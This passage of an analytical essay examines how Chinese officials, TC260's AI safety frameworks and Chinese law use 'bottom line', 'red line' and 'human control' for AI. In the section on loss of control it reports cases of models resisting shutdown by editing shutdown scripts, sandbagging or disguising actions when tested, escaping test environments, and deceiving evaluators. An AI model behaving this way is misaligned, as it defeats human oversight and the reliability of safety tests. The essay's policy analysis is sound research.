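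The plan is more concrete about institutions than the Initiative. It supports two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and calls for both to start work soon. According to Yao and colleagues, the panel has 40 experts and a mandate to provide independent scientific assessments, and the first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue is a forum for exchanging views and coordinating policy. The panel could supply evidence for a red line, and countries could discuss one at the dialogue, but adopting it would require a separate agreement.

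China sent the plan to the UN Secretary-General four days after its release. The cover page of the Spanish version, the UN General Assembly's *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (2025), lists English as the original language, so the Spanish text was presumably translated from the official English version.

### The bottom line returns to the Security Council

Two months later, a Chinese official used "bottom line" at the UN again. On 24 September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told a high-level Security Council meeting on AI that countries must strictly adhere to the bottom line of peaceful use, security and controllability. This wording comes from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). "Bottom line" presumably translates *dixian*, though the ministry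 translated *dixian* as "red lines" after Xi met Biden in 2023.

Ma was clearer than Zhang about whom the line binds, since he addressed countries, but vaguer about what it forbids. He probably meant "peaceful use" to rule out using AI for aggression or to dominate others, because a ban on every military application would already put China and most other large powers in breach. Whether a particular use counts as aggression or domination is a matter of judgement.

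The next day Ma spoke again in New York, at the launch of the Global Dialogue. The English text, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025), mentions neither a bottom line nor a red line. Ma set out five principles, starting with sovereign equality, and warned that AI must not become an instrument of hegemony and that its governance must not become a privilege of rich countries.

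The same official used the phrase in one speech and left it out of another within about a day. In 2023, Zhang also used "bottom line" at the Security Council. Two speeches are too few to prove a habit, but they fit the idea that Chinese diplomats talk about a bottom line when the subject is security, and about rights and fairness when they address developing countries. The occasion explains the wording at least as well as a change of policy between 2023 and 2025 would.

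### Xi's speech in Shanghai

In a speech on 17 July 2026, Xi combined the bottom line with the human control formula. The second of his four observations on AI was about risk. Its main phrases are below, along with the sentence on loss of control from the end of the speech.

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 推动构建……体系 | promote the building of systems | "put in place" |
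| 筑牢安全底线 | build a firm safety bottom line | "strengthen the line of security" |
| 防范滥用恶用 | guard against abuse and malicious use | "prevent abuses and malicious use" |
| 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | ensure that AI is always under human control | "ensure that AI is always under human control" |
| 泛化国家安全概念 | overextend the concept of national security | "overstretching the national security concept" |
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | all the more promptly improve measures to prevent loss of control | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |

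Xi's human control formula is almost word for word the one in the 2023 Initiative, but the people responsible have changed. The Initiative's sentence was about R&D entities. Xi's sentence has no subject, which Chinese grammar allows, but he introduced his four observations with what "all countries" (各国) should do. The natural reading is that he was asking governments to keep AI under control, and the "we" in the English version fits this reading.

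This is a real step towards a possible international agreement, because states can make commitments to one another, whereas a duty on laboratories has to go through each country's own law. But Xi asked for laws and warning systems without specifying what they should cover. The bottom line is something for countries to build up (筑牢, a verb also used for dams and defences), so the phrase is closer to the Party's habit of preparing for the worst than to a ban.

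The passage's position is also new. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina, notes that safety used to come near the end of Chinese leaders' remarks on AI or get a brief mention among other topics. She thinks Beijing took the risks of foundation models less seriously while Chinese models lagged behind, and that it now has more reason to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns. Lu considers it an open question whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

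### What English readers saw

The official English translation renders "bottom line" as "line of security", an odd phrase that could mean a defensive position or a police cordon but does not suggest a minimum. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated the phrase in its summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), and MIRI quoted it from that translation in its memo for US readers.

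Other accounts omitted the line of security. Xinhua's English summary, carried by China Daily as *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), keeps the mention of human control and the complaint about national security. DW, the German broadcaster, replaced the line with an ellipsis when it quoted the key sentence. The editors may have cut it for length, or because it meant little.

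The phrase does appear in English in another document from the same conference. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) reproduces the host's summary of the meeting, and its seventh point includes the words "secure the bottom line of security" and the human control formula. The translators of the speech could also have written "bottom line", so they did not use it by choice.

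The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (preventing accidents) and security (defending against attackers). The Initiative and the Action Plan list the same four qualities for AI: 安全性, 可靠性, 可控性 and 公平性. The official translators translated the first as "secure" in 2023 and "safety" in 2025. In English, Zhang's bottom line was about "safety" and Xi's line is about "security", but the Chinese word is the same in both. A reader who compared only the English versions could wrongly conclude that the concern had shifted from accidents to attackers.

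The chair's statement goes beyond the speech in some respects. It calls on leading AI companies to proceed prudently, equip large language models with necessary guardrails and deploy their most advanced models safely. It also requires AI agents to have boundaries on their behaviour and clearly defined authority to make decisions. A requirement for boundaries is closer to a red line than a general call for safety, because a company with none would clearly breach it. But the statement does not specify where the boundaries should be, so a company could comply by setting loose ones.

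### The objection to "overstretching" national security

Straight after the human control formula, Xi asked countries to oppose both stretching the concept of national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Some foreign reporters treated this request as the main news. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, put it in the opening sentence and mentioned human control later.

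Zhang made the same complaint in 2023, when he told the Security Council that China firmly opposed attempts to obstruct other countries' technology on various pretexts. He blamed 个别发达国家, which can mean one developed country or a few. The UN's translators chose "certain developed countries", while the mission's version has "a certain developed country", which almost certainly means the United States. Ma repeated the objection to overstretching in September 2025.

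Xi's two demands together called for stronger protection against AI risks and for limits on the reasons a country may give for acting on its own. They would rule out a red line that Washington defined and enforced by cutting off chips to countries it distrusted, but not a prohibition that all countries negotiated and that applied equally to US and Chinese laboratories. The passage is therefore an objection to one way of enforcing limits, and gives little evidence of whether China would accept the limits themselves.

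China may find the principle awkward to follow. Arcesati mentions 2026 media reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to some Chinese open models. She could not tell whether the motive was worry about the AI systems themselves or fear of losing technology to competitors. If Beijing's motive is fear of losing technology, Xi's complaint could also apply to his own government.

### What would count as a breach of human control?

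The human control formula does not specify what conduct would breach it. That depends on what counts as control, as with the two legal tests in Tsinghua CISS's glossary. Chinese officials and Party writers have suggested several other meanings of control.

According to Zhang, people have control if they can press the stop button at a critical moment. A power company that lets an AI agent plan its repairs and send out crews would meet this standard if its engineers could shut the agent down during a storm, even if nobody had looked at its decisions for weeks. It would fail if the agent kept running after the shutdown command or had copied itself to another machine.

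The Initiative's sentence on developers suggests a stricter test, since it mentions human control alongside technology that people can audit, supervise and trace. An agent that people could switch off might still fail this test if no engineer could reconstruct why it had sent every crew to the same town.

The day before Xi's speech, the Party's top theory journal published an essay with a broader view of human control. According to Arcesati, it suggests that human control includes preserving human judgement, subjectivity and power in the age of AI. Under this broader view, the repair agent could breach the formula without doing anything wrong if the staff approved all its plans without thinking, until nobody at the company could plan repairs any more.

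Arcesati finds it unclear from the speech whether China's leaders share the worry of many AI safety researchers that a system might pursue goals its makers never intended. But she takes Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险) as a possible sign of concern about flaws in the models themselves. She adds that he had already raised loss of control in January 2026, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general.

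It is also unclear which humans should have control. In the Initiative, China makes developers responsible for human control, and in the preceding point encourages them to share AI as open source. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it can't switch off the copies. China is very unlikely to mean that the developer must stay in control, because every such release would then breach the formula, and Xi promoted open source in the same speech as human control. But if control by any human is enough, a gang that uses a model for fraud also satisfies the formula. Xi covered such uses in a separate phrase on abuse and malicious use.

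The texts differ on whom the formula binds. If a laboratory lost control of a system, the laboratory would have failed under the Initiative. Under Xi's version, its government might also have failed, if it lacked the laws and warning systems he asked for. Neither text provides for an investigation or gives other countries a right to demand that the system be shut down. The Initiative asks for accountability mechanisms (问责机制) and clear responsibilities, but leaves others to write the rules for any penalties.

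Xi's closing remarks make a fixed threshold even less likely. In the Chinese version, the faster the technology develops, the more precisely governments must judge how strictly to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve their measures against loss of control. This duty grows with the technology, so measures that are adequate one year could be inadequate the next. The English version reduces it to a general need to keep refining the measures. The Chinese wording is reasonable advice for a regulator, but it doesn't set a point at which a country could be said to have crossed a line.

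Zhang's stop button would be the easiest of these ideas to turn into a rule, because an inspector could test it by giving the command at an inconvenient moment. Xi did not repeat the idea, and neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan includes it.

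## The "safety bottom line" in the three AI Safety Governance Frameworks

Xi and China's diplomats have not defined the threshold for the AI bottom line. A technical document could still do so, as maps and quotas did for the farmland red line. TC260's three frameworks are the obvious place to look because they deal only with AI risk. The frameworks now treat loss of control as a present danger and human survival as something to protect, and they include a scheme for grading risks. But they don't appear to set a grade at which a developer must stop.

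### The clause that contains the bottom line

The safety bottom line appears in clause 1.1, the first governance principle. In Framework 3.0, TC260 starts the clause by encouraging innovation and recommending regulatory "sandboxes", supervised settings where companies can try new technology and correct their mistakes. It then calls for strictly holding the safety bottom line (严守安全底线) and taking timely measures against risks to the public's lawful rights and interests, the public interest, national security, and the survival and development of humanity (人类生存发展).

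Chinese officials also use the verb 严守 ("strictly hold") for the farmland red line, as in the title of the Harbin account of land management. In Shanghai, Xi used 筑牢 ("build firmly"). The 严守 in clause 1.1 is stricter, since officials can only hold a line that already exists.

The official English of TC260's Framework 1.0 has no bottom line in clause 1.1. The table compares it with the Chinese of Framework 3.0.

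| Framework 3.0, Chinese | Literal meaning | Framework 1.0, official English |
|---|---|---|
| 鼓励发展创新 | encourage development and innovation | "We encourage development and innovation" |
| 采取包容态度 | take an inclusive attitude | "take an inclusive approach" |
| 严守安全底线 | strictly hold the safety bottom line | "We make every effort to ensure AI safety" |
| 及时采取措施 | take timely measures | "will take timely measures" |

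The other phrases correspond closely, so the 2024 Chinese clause very probably included "bottom line" too, and the translators replaced it with a blander phrase. Xi's translators did much the same two years later. The English alone can't confirm the 2024 wording, because the drafters could have changed that one phrase between versions.

The evidence for Framework 2.0 is indirect. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article, describes that version as a move from a static list of risks to governance over AI's whole life cycle. It also cites a commentary on the CAC's website in which Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote that the framework aims to guard the bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. This shows that a commentator on the regulator's own site understood the framework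 as protecting a bottom line, but Wang was paraphrasing, so it doesn't prove that clause 1.1 contained the words 严守安全底线.

The translation changes what a reader would think TC260 had promised. A company that promises to make every effort to ensure safety can keep that promise and still have a serious accident. If it promises to hold a bottom line, it breaks the promise when the line is breached, however hard it tried.

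The English of the later frameworks needs the same caution. The bilingual table of contents of Framework 3.0 translates 衍生 as "secondary" in the chapter on risks and as "derivative" in the chapter on countermeasures. Someone reading only the English could mistake these for two different kinds of risk.

### When human survival joined the list

Framework 1.0 called for timely measures against threats to national security, harm to the public interest, and infringement of individuals' rights and interests. Framework 3.0 keeps all three and adds threats to human survival and development. It also reverses the order, starting with the public's rights and ending with humanity. The new order may be meant to put people before the state, or just to run from small to large.

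Version 2.0 was the first of the frameworks to mention human survival, in the loss-of-control principle that Tsinghua CISS quotes. Version 1.0 has no similar language, even in its passage on AI seizing control from humans. Version 3.0 moved the phrase to clause 1.1. This was probably an editorial change, because TC260 rewrote the loss-of-control principle around Xi's July sentence, which doesn't mention survival.

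In Framework 2.0, the phrase described what could happen if humans lost control of AI. Its new position in clause 1.1 of Framework 3.0 broadens it to cover any AI risk to human survival, including a pathogen that terrorists design with the help of a model that follows all their instructions.

The drafters made a related change to the introduction of the same chapter. In 2024 it included commitments to safeguard national sovereignty, security and development interests, and to protect the rights of citizens and organisations. The 2026 introduction replaces both with a sentence on catastrophic risk. National security is still in clause 1.1, but the opening of the document now sounds less like domestic security policy, which would suit a text that TC260 wants foreigners to read.

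Clause 1.1 is still a vague limit. It does not forbid any particular conduct, and any risk that harms one of the four listed interests triggers it, whether from a chatbot that leaks customers' addresses or a system that endangers humanity. It also leaves unclear who must act, because the Chinese sentence has no subject and the "we" in the 2024 English version could mean TC260, the government or everyone involved in AI. The only consequence it specifies is "timely measures", which could be anything from a software patch to a permanent shutdown.

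The chapter that contains the bottom line also includes the goal of promoting AI innovation. In both 2024 and 2026, TC260 made this the first priority (第一要务) and treated preventing risk as the starting point and aim of governance. Bottom-line thinking also combines pursuing a goal with preventing risk.

### Loss of control becomes a present risk

In Framework 1.0, loss of control was the last item on a list of ethical risks, after discrimination and changes to the traditional social order, and its heading placed it "in the future". TC260 described an AI that could acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt to take control from humans.

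Framework 1.0 proposed far too little to address this danger. A table at the end pairs each risk with countermeasures, and the only technical one for uncontrollable AI is emergency management for systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure. This would not cover an AI that had copied itself onto rented servers, because it would be outside those sectors.

The 2024 text did mention human control, in its guidelines for users in key areas. TC260 asked these users to keep AI under human authorisation and control, to avoid relying on it for every decision, and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. The duty therefore fell on organisations that used the system, such as a hospital or ministry, whereas the Initiative, which Framework 1.0 was meant to implement, placed it on those who build AI. The 2024 guidelines for developers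 called for reliable alignment algorithms, meaning methods for making a model's behaviour fit human values, but did not include the wording on human control.

Geopolitechs compares Framework 1.0 to a declaration of goals and principles. The 2025 version ranked loss of control much higher, making it one of five governance principles. Wang called the shift to keeping technology under human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance. TC260 also added an appendix of fundamental principles for trustworthy AI. Sheehan and Singer report that the appendix puts loss of control first and calls for a system of human control.

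The 24th issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged loss-of-control risks from artificial general intelligence but ranked them as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought them unlikely in the near term. The principle in Framework 2.0 therefore did not reflect a consensus that loss of control should take priority over other problems.

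By September 2026 TC260 was writing about loss of control as something with precedents. Framework 3.0 sorts risks into three categories, and the subject comes up in all of them:

- Among inherent risks, a model may break rules to finish a task, take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions.
- Among application risks, an agent with a legitimate goal may launch a cyberattack on its own, and one out-of-control robot may disrupt a whole group of them.
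- Among derivative risks, AI may escape human control altogether.

A boxed passage gives examples that TC260 attributes to industry reports. Some models refused users' instructions to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script so they could continue. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or disguised what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Some also broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real outside systems.

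TC260 concludes that such behaviour creates new challenges for controllability, interruptibility (可中断性) and the reliability of safety tests. Interruptibility is the closest the frameworks come to Ambassador Zhang Jun's stop button, but TC260 presents it here as a difficulty and does not make it a condition of release.

Clause 1.5, the loss-of-control principle, changed accordingly and now opens with agents whose behaviour gets out of control (智能体行为失控), which TC260 calls a prominent risk. The rest is mostly Xi's sentence from July, with the human control formula at the end.

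Parts of that sentence are older than the Shanghai speech. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) quotes Xi telling a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China should set up systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. Framework 1.0 had recommended emergency plans and drills for AI incidents in September 2024. The measures in clause 1.5 are therefore familiar Chinese risk management, but Xi and TC260 have more recently become willing to connect them to loss of control.

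### Recursive self-improvement and catastrophic risk

Framework 3.0 gives its most far-reaching warning in the preface, where TC260 writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn and optimise by themselves and improve recursively (自我递归提升). Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next generation faster. The committee asks whether the speed and direction of the technology could go beyond what humans can anticipate and control.

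In the preface, TC260 says the possibility needs attention and vigilance (需要予以关注和警惕). This is a striking admission from a standards body, but TC260 does not propose any action there, such as having developers report such work, get permission for it or keep a human in charge of it.

The sentence on catastrophic risk is slightly more active. In the introduction to the chapter on principles, TC260 calls for actively researching consensus-based norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (积极研究应对人工智能灾难性风险的共识性准则). Because TC260 calls only for 研究 ("research" or "study"), an official could comply by commissioning a report. 准则 ("norms" or "guidelines") are looser than rules or prohibitions. They also depend on consensus, and TC260 does not specify here whose agreement is needed.

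The sentence probably predates Framework 3.0. A November 2025 version of Zhang and colleagues' paper quoted the framework's call for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks, when version 2.0 was in force. If so, TC260 kept the idea for a second year, which makes it less likely that one drafter added it only for rhetorical effect.

Any such norms would first need a definition of catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues suggest defining it as an exceptionally destructive event that persistently affects many people over a wide area, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They note that this is consistent with the most severe tier in China's national plan for natural disaster relief. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need mass monitoring and prevention.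 Chinese officials could therefore borrow existing categories, but they could apply a damage threshold only after a disaster. A norm meant to prevent catastrophe would have to apply earlier, to what a model can do or what a company does with it.

The forums proposed for agreeing on such norms also changed between frameworks. In 2024, TC260 supported a new institution within the UN framework and cooperation through APEC, the G20 and BRICS, and proposed studying an alliance for AI safety governance. Clause 1.4 of Framework 3.0 describes the World AI Cooperation Organization, the new body in Shanghai, as an authoritative and open platform, and expresses hope that a global governance framework with broad consensus will soon take shape. Hosting the organisation would give Beijing more influence over the norms, but they would cover the most advanced laboratories only if the United States took part.

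### How the risk grades work

A grading scheme could in principle make the bottom line specific, because regulators could attach a duty to each grade. Framework 1.0 proposed grading AI systems by their features, functions and application scenarios. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says in its summary *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the second version added grades for the risks. Grading the risk makes sense because the same software can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

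The scheme uses three criteria, which Framework 3.0 keeps in clause 1.2. Suppose, for example, that a company sells hospitals an AI system that handles prescriptions.

1. **Application scenario (应用场景).** The assessor looks at where the system works and what an error could do there. A wrong dose can kill a patient, so this system starts from a more serious position than one that books appointments.
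2. **Level of intelligence (智能化水平).** This is roughly how capable and independent the system is. If it drafts a prescription and a doctor has to sign it, the doctor can catch mistakes. If it sends the order to the pharmacy itself, nobody may notice until the patient has taken the drug.
3. **Scale of use (应用规模).** In one clinic, a flaw affects that clinic's patients. In 400 hospitals, the same flaw could harm people all over the country on the same day.
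4. **Grade.** The assessor combines the three judgements. SESEC lists five possible results: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk.
5. **Measures.** The safeguards should match the grade.

The version that drafts prescriptions for one clinic might be rated a moderate or considerable risk, and the one that sends its own orders in 400 hospitals could well be rated a major risk. These ratings are illustrative, and two careful assessors could disagree, because someone still has to decide how many hospitals or how much independence moves a system up a grade.

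Sheehan and Singer report that regulators in each sector are supposed to adapt the grading rubric to their own field, so health officials would presumably decide the hospital case. The national standard that TC260 plans to base on the scheme could also set firmer boundaries.

It is less clear what each grade triggers. Clause 1.2 requires only that measures correspond to the grade, and SESEC lists the five grades without giving a consequence for any of them. The law scholar Wen Yuheng told state television that the required safeguards rise and fall with the risk that innovation turns out to carry. In the prescription example, one could reasonably expect the more independent version to require outside testing and a doctor's approval. But a company could not tell from the grade "major" what it had to do.

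Checks on companies exist in outline. In a CCTV report on Framework 3.0, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, described a combination of self-assessment by companies, third-party verification, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. He said testing should continue throughout the process and change as the technology does. He did not connect any of these checks to a particular grade.

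The five risk grades are also separate from the severity levels in the emergency guidelines for generative AI that TC260 issued in September 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, those guidelines sort incidents that have already happened into four levels and ten categories. The risk grades classify what could happen, so they would be a better place for a limit that stops a dangerous system before release.

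### Does any grade prohibit anything?

Based on the evidence above, the answer is no. The highest grade, "extremely serious risk", describes how bad the outcome could be but doesn't specify what anyone must do about it. By contrast, ISACA's *Navigating Global AI Governance Privacy Implications in EU and China Frameworks* lists "prohibited" as the first of the EU AI Act's four categories, so a company can tell from the name alone that a system in that category is banned.

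The scheme contains no prohibition, but a Chinese regulator could still forbid the operation of a system with an extremely serious risk, since a ban would be one way of matching the measure to the risk's grade.

In *论风险分级分类规制的法治化*, Song Hualin (2025), a law professor at Nankai University, discusses risk grading in Chinese regulation generally. He wants legislation to set up the grading system in broad terms and administrative agencies to write the detailed criteria, with procedures that make those criteria democratic and reasonable. Agencies could then use licences or bans in high-risk fields, and filing or disclosure requirements in low-risk ones. TC260 has instead issued its grades as voluntary guidance before any law attaches bans or licences to them.

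Framework 1.0 came closer to a legal trigger by recommending registration for AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", and for systems in specific industries. It also recommended requiring these systems to have safety protection throughout their life cycle. TC260 didn't give a figure for the threshold. Even if it had, the government would have learned of powerful systems through registration, but registration wouldn't have stopped companies from building them.

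Chinese researchers outside the government have written a framework with a stopping point. Zhang and colleagues describe the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025. It has "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. When a model gets close to a yellow line, the developer should add protection and oversight. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release. One red line concerns lowering the barriers to acquiring harmful biological agents, and the framework links it to specific tests. This framework is also voluntary, so TC260 could have included stopping points in its own frameworks without making them binding.

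Some recommendations in the TC260 frameworks are specific enough to resemble prohibitions. The 2024 framework recommends that developers keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training sets, and that AI systems not provide services beyond their preset scope. An auditor could check compliance with either of these, whereas nobody could check compliance with the bottom line itself. Both are still only recommendations, however, and neither depends on a risk grade.

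In the state television interview that 华侨网 republished, the interviewer said that Framework 3.0 specified prohibited acts for downloading and using open-source models and had drawn red lines (明确了禁止性行为，划出了红线). The English excerpts in China Daily mention open-source safety but not the prohibited acts or the red lines.

The remark shows that a state broadcaster was willing to apply *hongxian* ("red line") to AI rules inside China. But the term came from the interviewer, not TC260, and Wen did not use it in his answer. He said that governance should avoid looking for a fixed balance between safety and innovation. The red lines in question cover what people do with open models. They would not limit how capable a model may become or involve other countries.

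### Can voluntary guidance draw a line?

One objection to treating any of this as a bottom line is that nobody has to follow the frameworks, so a company that ignores them has not crossed a line. On this reading, 严守安全底线 ("strictly hold the safety bottom line") is advice to be careful. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024), written for clients of the law firm Haynes Boone, describes Framework 1.0 as non-binding but helpful guidance.

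Wen's comparison of the framework to a regulator's ruler is one reply. He also said that firms that follow it voluntarily will win more trust from users. The ruler comparison has some force in China, where companies depend on regulators' goodwill and so have reason to meet expectations that aren't in any law. The revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 strengthens the point because, according to Zhang and colleagues, it now has language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on security oversight. A regulator deciding whether a company had adequately assessed its risks could reasonably start with TC260's list.

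Guidance can also become a formal standard. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CCTV that industry bodies could collect case studies, share incident information, and bring users and security firms together to write group standards. These might later become industry or national standards. TC260's earlier work on labelling AI-generated content similarly moved from framework to standard.

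But Wen did not cite a case in which a regulator had used the framework against a company, and regulators can only apply it to things they know how to test. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technical support centre, which helped to draft Framework 3.0, told CCTV that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails. If regulators can't yet test guardrails routinely, they can't certify that a model would accept a shutdown command under pressure.

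Xinhua made a larger claim in a commentary two days after Xi's speech, writing that Chinese standards had marked out ethical safety boundaries and a bottom line for AI (划定人工智能伦理安全边界与底线). It did not specify where the boundaries were. One standard from this period, GB/T 45654-2025 on generative AI services, covers 31 categories of risk and includes numerical thresholds for evaluation. Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that regulators are willing to set quantitative requirements. The categories concern content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability, so the measurable limits Chinese regulators have set apply mainly to model outputs.

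The binding rules have the same emphasis. Under the CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider must register its model and pass a security assessment before release if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise society. The tests include whether the model upholds core socialist values. A company that used a powerful model only inside its own laboratory, to help design the next one, would probably not trigger these requirements, even though the recursive self-improvement mentioned in the preface to Framework 3.0 would most likely begin with such internal use.

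## Prohibitions China has named or accepted

China's diplomatic texts and technical frameworks contain hardly any outright bans on AI, but the Chinese state has supported some prohibitions. Chinese regulators already forbid AI services to produce certain content, Chinese diplomats have proposed a treaty against one class of autonomous weapon, and Xi agreed with Biden that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials have talked about "red lines" only in domestic law.

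### Red lines in domestic law

On 9 November 2025, Vice-Minister of Justice Li Mingzheng told a forum at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that China would "precisely set legal red lines and high lines" for AI. The report of the forum is in English (Jiang, 2025, *Officials call for legal 'red lines' to guide AI growth at Wuzhen*). "Red lines" presumably translates *hongxian* (红线), though Chinese officials have sometimes translated *dixian* as "red line" too. In Party language, a "high line" (*gaoxian*, 高线) is usually a standard to aspire to, so Li seems to have been promising both prohibitions and goals.

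He did not name any act that the red lines would forbid. But given his ministry's role in legislation, they would be clauses in Chinese law, and other countries would not be party to them.

Remarks by the forum's other speakers give some idea of what he meant. Yang Jianwen, a deputy director of the CAC, warned about data security gaps, biased algorithms and deepfakes, and asked for stronger enforcement against illegal or abusive uses of AI. Beijing's chief prosecutor, Zhu Yapin, listed offences that the city's prosecutors focus on, including illegally deleting AI training data and stealing data from AI companies' cloud servers, both of which are crimes against AI companies. In Jiang's account, no speaker described an AI system acting against its operators' wishes.

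China already has bans of the kind Li was discussing. The CAC's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and impose duties on providers and users. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons, in *人工智能的法律探究* (2024), calls the measures China's first dedicated legislation on the subject. Article 4 forbids generating content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, as well as content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. Article 11 bars providers from collecting personal information they don't need. These bans use the ordinary legal phrase 不得 ("must not") rather than *hongxian*.

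The bans are fairly clear on the four questions of conduct, threshold, addressee and consequence. The conduct is specific, although a regulator has to judge whether a particular chatbot answer incites subversion. The measures cover companies that offer a service to the public in China and its users. Providers who break the rules face penalties under other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, and regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a problem or the case is serious. Under the revised Cybersecurity Law, the worst violations can cost a company 10 million yuan and an individual 1 million, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

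That revision was the newest statute on the subject when Li spoke, and it added no ban on AI conduct. Its article on AI, the first in the law to mention the technology, supports research, training data and computing infrastructure, and calls for stronger ethical norms and safety oversight.

The CAC's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, contain exact figures, as does the national standard for generative AI services. According to Inside Privacy, network operators must report an incident within four hours if, for example, it leaks the personal information of a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan. The rules require reporting and don't prohibit anything, but drafters could also use exact figures to set a limit on an AI system.

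People close to the state also use "red line" when discussing AI outside legislation, as the state television interviewer did when asking about Framework 3.0's rules on open-source models. Li Yan directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-affiliated think tank. In the first issue of the Fudan University journal *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026), Li recommends scientifically defined risk thresholds and safety "red lines" for global governance. This recommendation is closer to what the scientists want because it concerns rules between countries, but it does not commit the government.

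### The scholars' negative list

In August 2023, legal scholars in a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a stronger domestic limit in a draft model AI law, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023). The draft is unofficial and has no legal force.

The scholars wanted a "negative list" of AI products and services that nobody could research, develop or provide without a permit from the state body responsible for AI. Applicants would need, among other things, specialists in human supervision, an emergency response plan suited to the risks, and a Chinese citizen in charge. The body would normally decide within 45 days of accepting a complete application. It could suspend a permit if a developer broke the law and a major security incident followed, and revoke it if the developer didn't fix the problem in time.

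The list would work much like the farmland red line, since the right authority could permit what the law otherwise forbids. It would also apply earlier than the interim measures do. A company might need permission before training a model, even one it never planned to offer to the public.

The weakness is that the scholars left the list for the authority to write. They told it to consider how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if somebody attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally acquired and used it. Because a person causes the harm in all of these cases, a model that escaped its operators' control would fit the criteria poorly. However, DigiChina's translation also includes a general principle that humans must be able to supervise and control AI continuously.

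Other scholars' drafts followed, including a second version of the model law. In 2024 *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a Beijing law symposium, noted that the aims, structure and detailed rules of an AI law were still in dispute. *中國人工智能立法*, an essay in a Hong Kong journal, reports that by June 2026 the government had committed to more research on AI legislation and to moving the drafting forward. A statute could therefore give Li Mingzheng's red lines some content, but it is too early to know whether it would include anything like the negative list.

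### Five features of an unacceptable weapon

China has gone further on weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a UN treaty that restricts arms considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate, and its members have a group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to that group in English only, proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" systems, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate.

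An unacceptable system has five features:

- Lethality: it carries enough of a payload to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes in or controls the system at any point in its task.
- Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

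China suggested that states work towards a legal instrument for weapons with all five characteristics, like the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. This was a serious model to choose because the protocol is a binding part of the same convention, and China is a party to the convention and all five of its protocols. The working paper does not use the terms "red line" or "bottom line".

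According to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, China used the five features in 2018 to define lethal autonomous weapons in general. In 2022 it used them to define only the unacceptable ones and left the general definition for further discussion.

The description of acceptable weapons also helps explain the human control formula. More than a year before the Initiative, China wrote that such weapons may be highly autonomous but are "always under human control". By this it meant that people can use them securely and reliably and suspend them at any time, and that the weapons comply with the basic principles of the laws of war, such as distinguishing soldiers from civilians. An inspector could test the power to suspend a weapon, as with Ambassador Zhang Jun's stop button.

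### Why the ban would cover so little

The main criticism of the proposal is that it bans a weapon only if the weapon has all five features. China confirmed this reading at the July 2022 session in Geneva. Canada worried that the emphasis on lethality could allow non-lethal autonomous weapons, and China answered that the features must be taken together, according to Acheson (2022), in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*.

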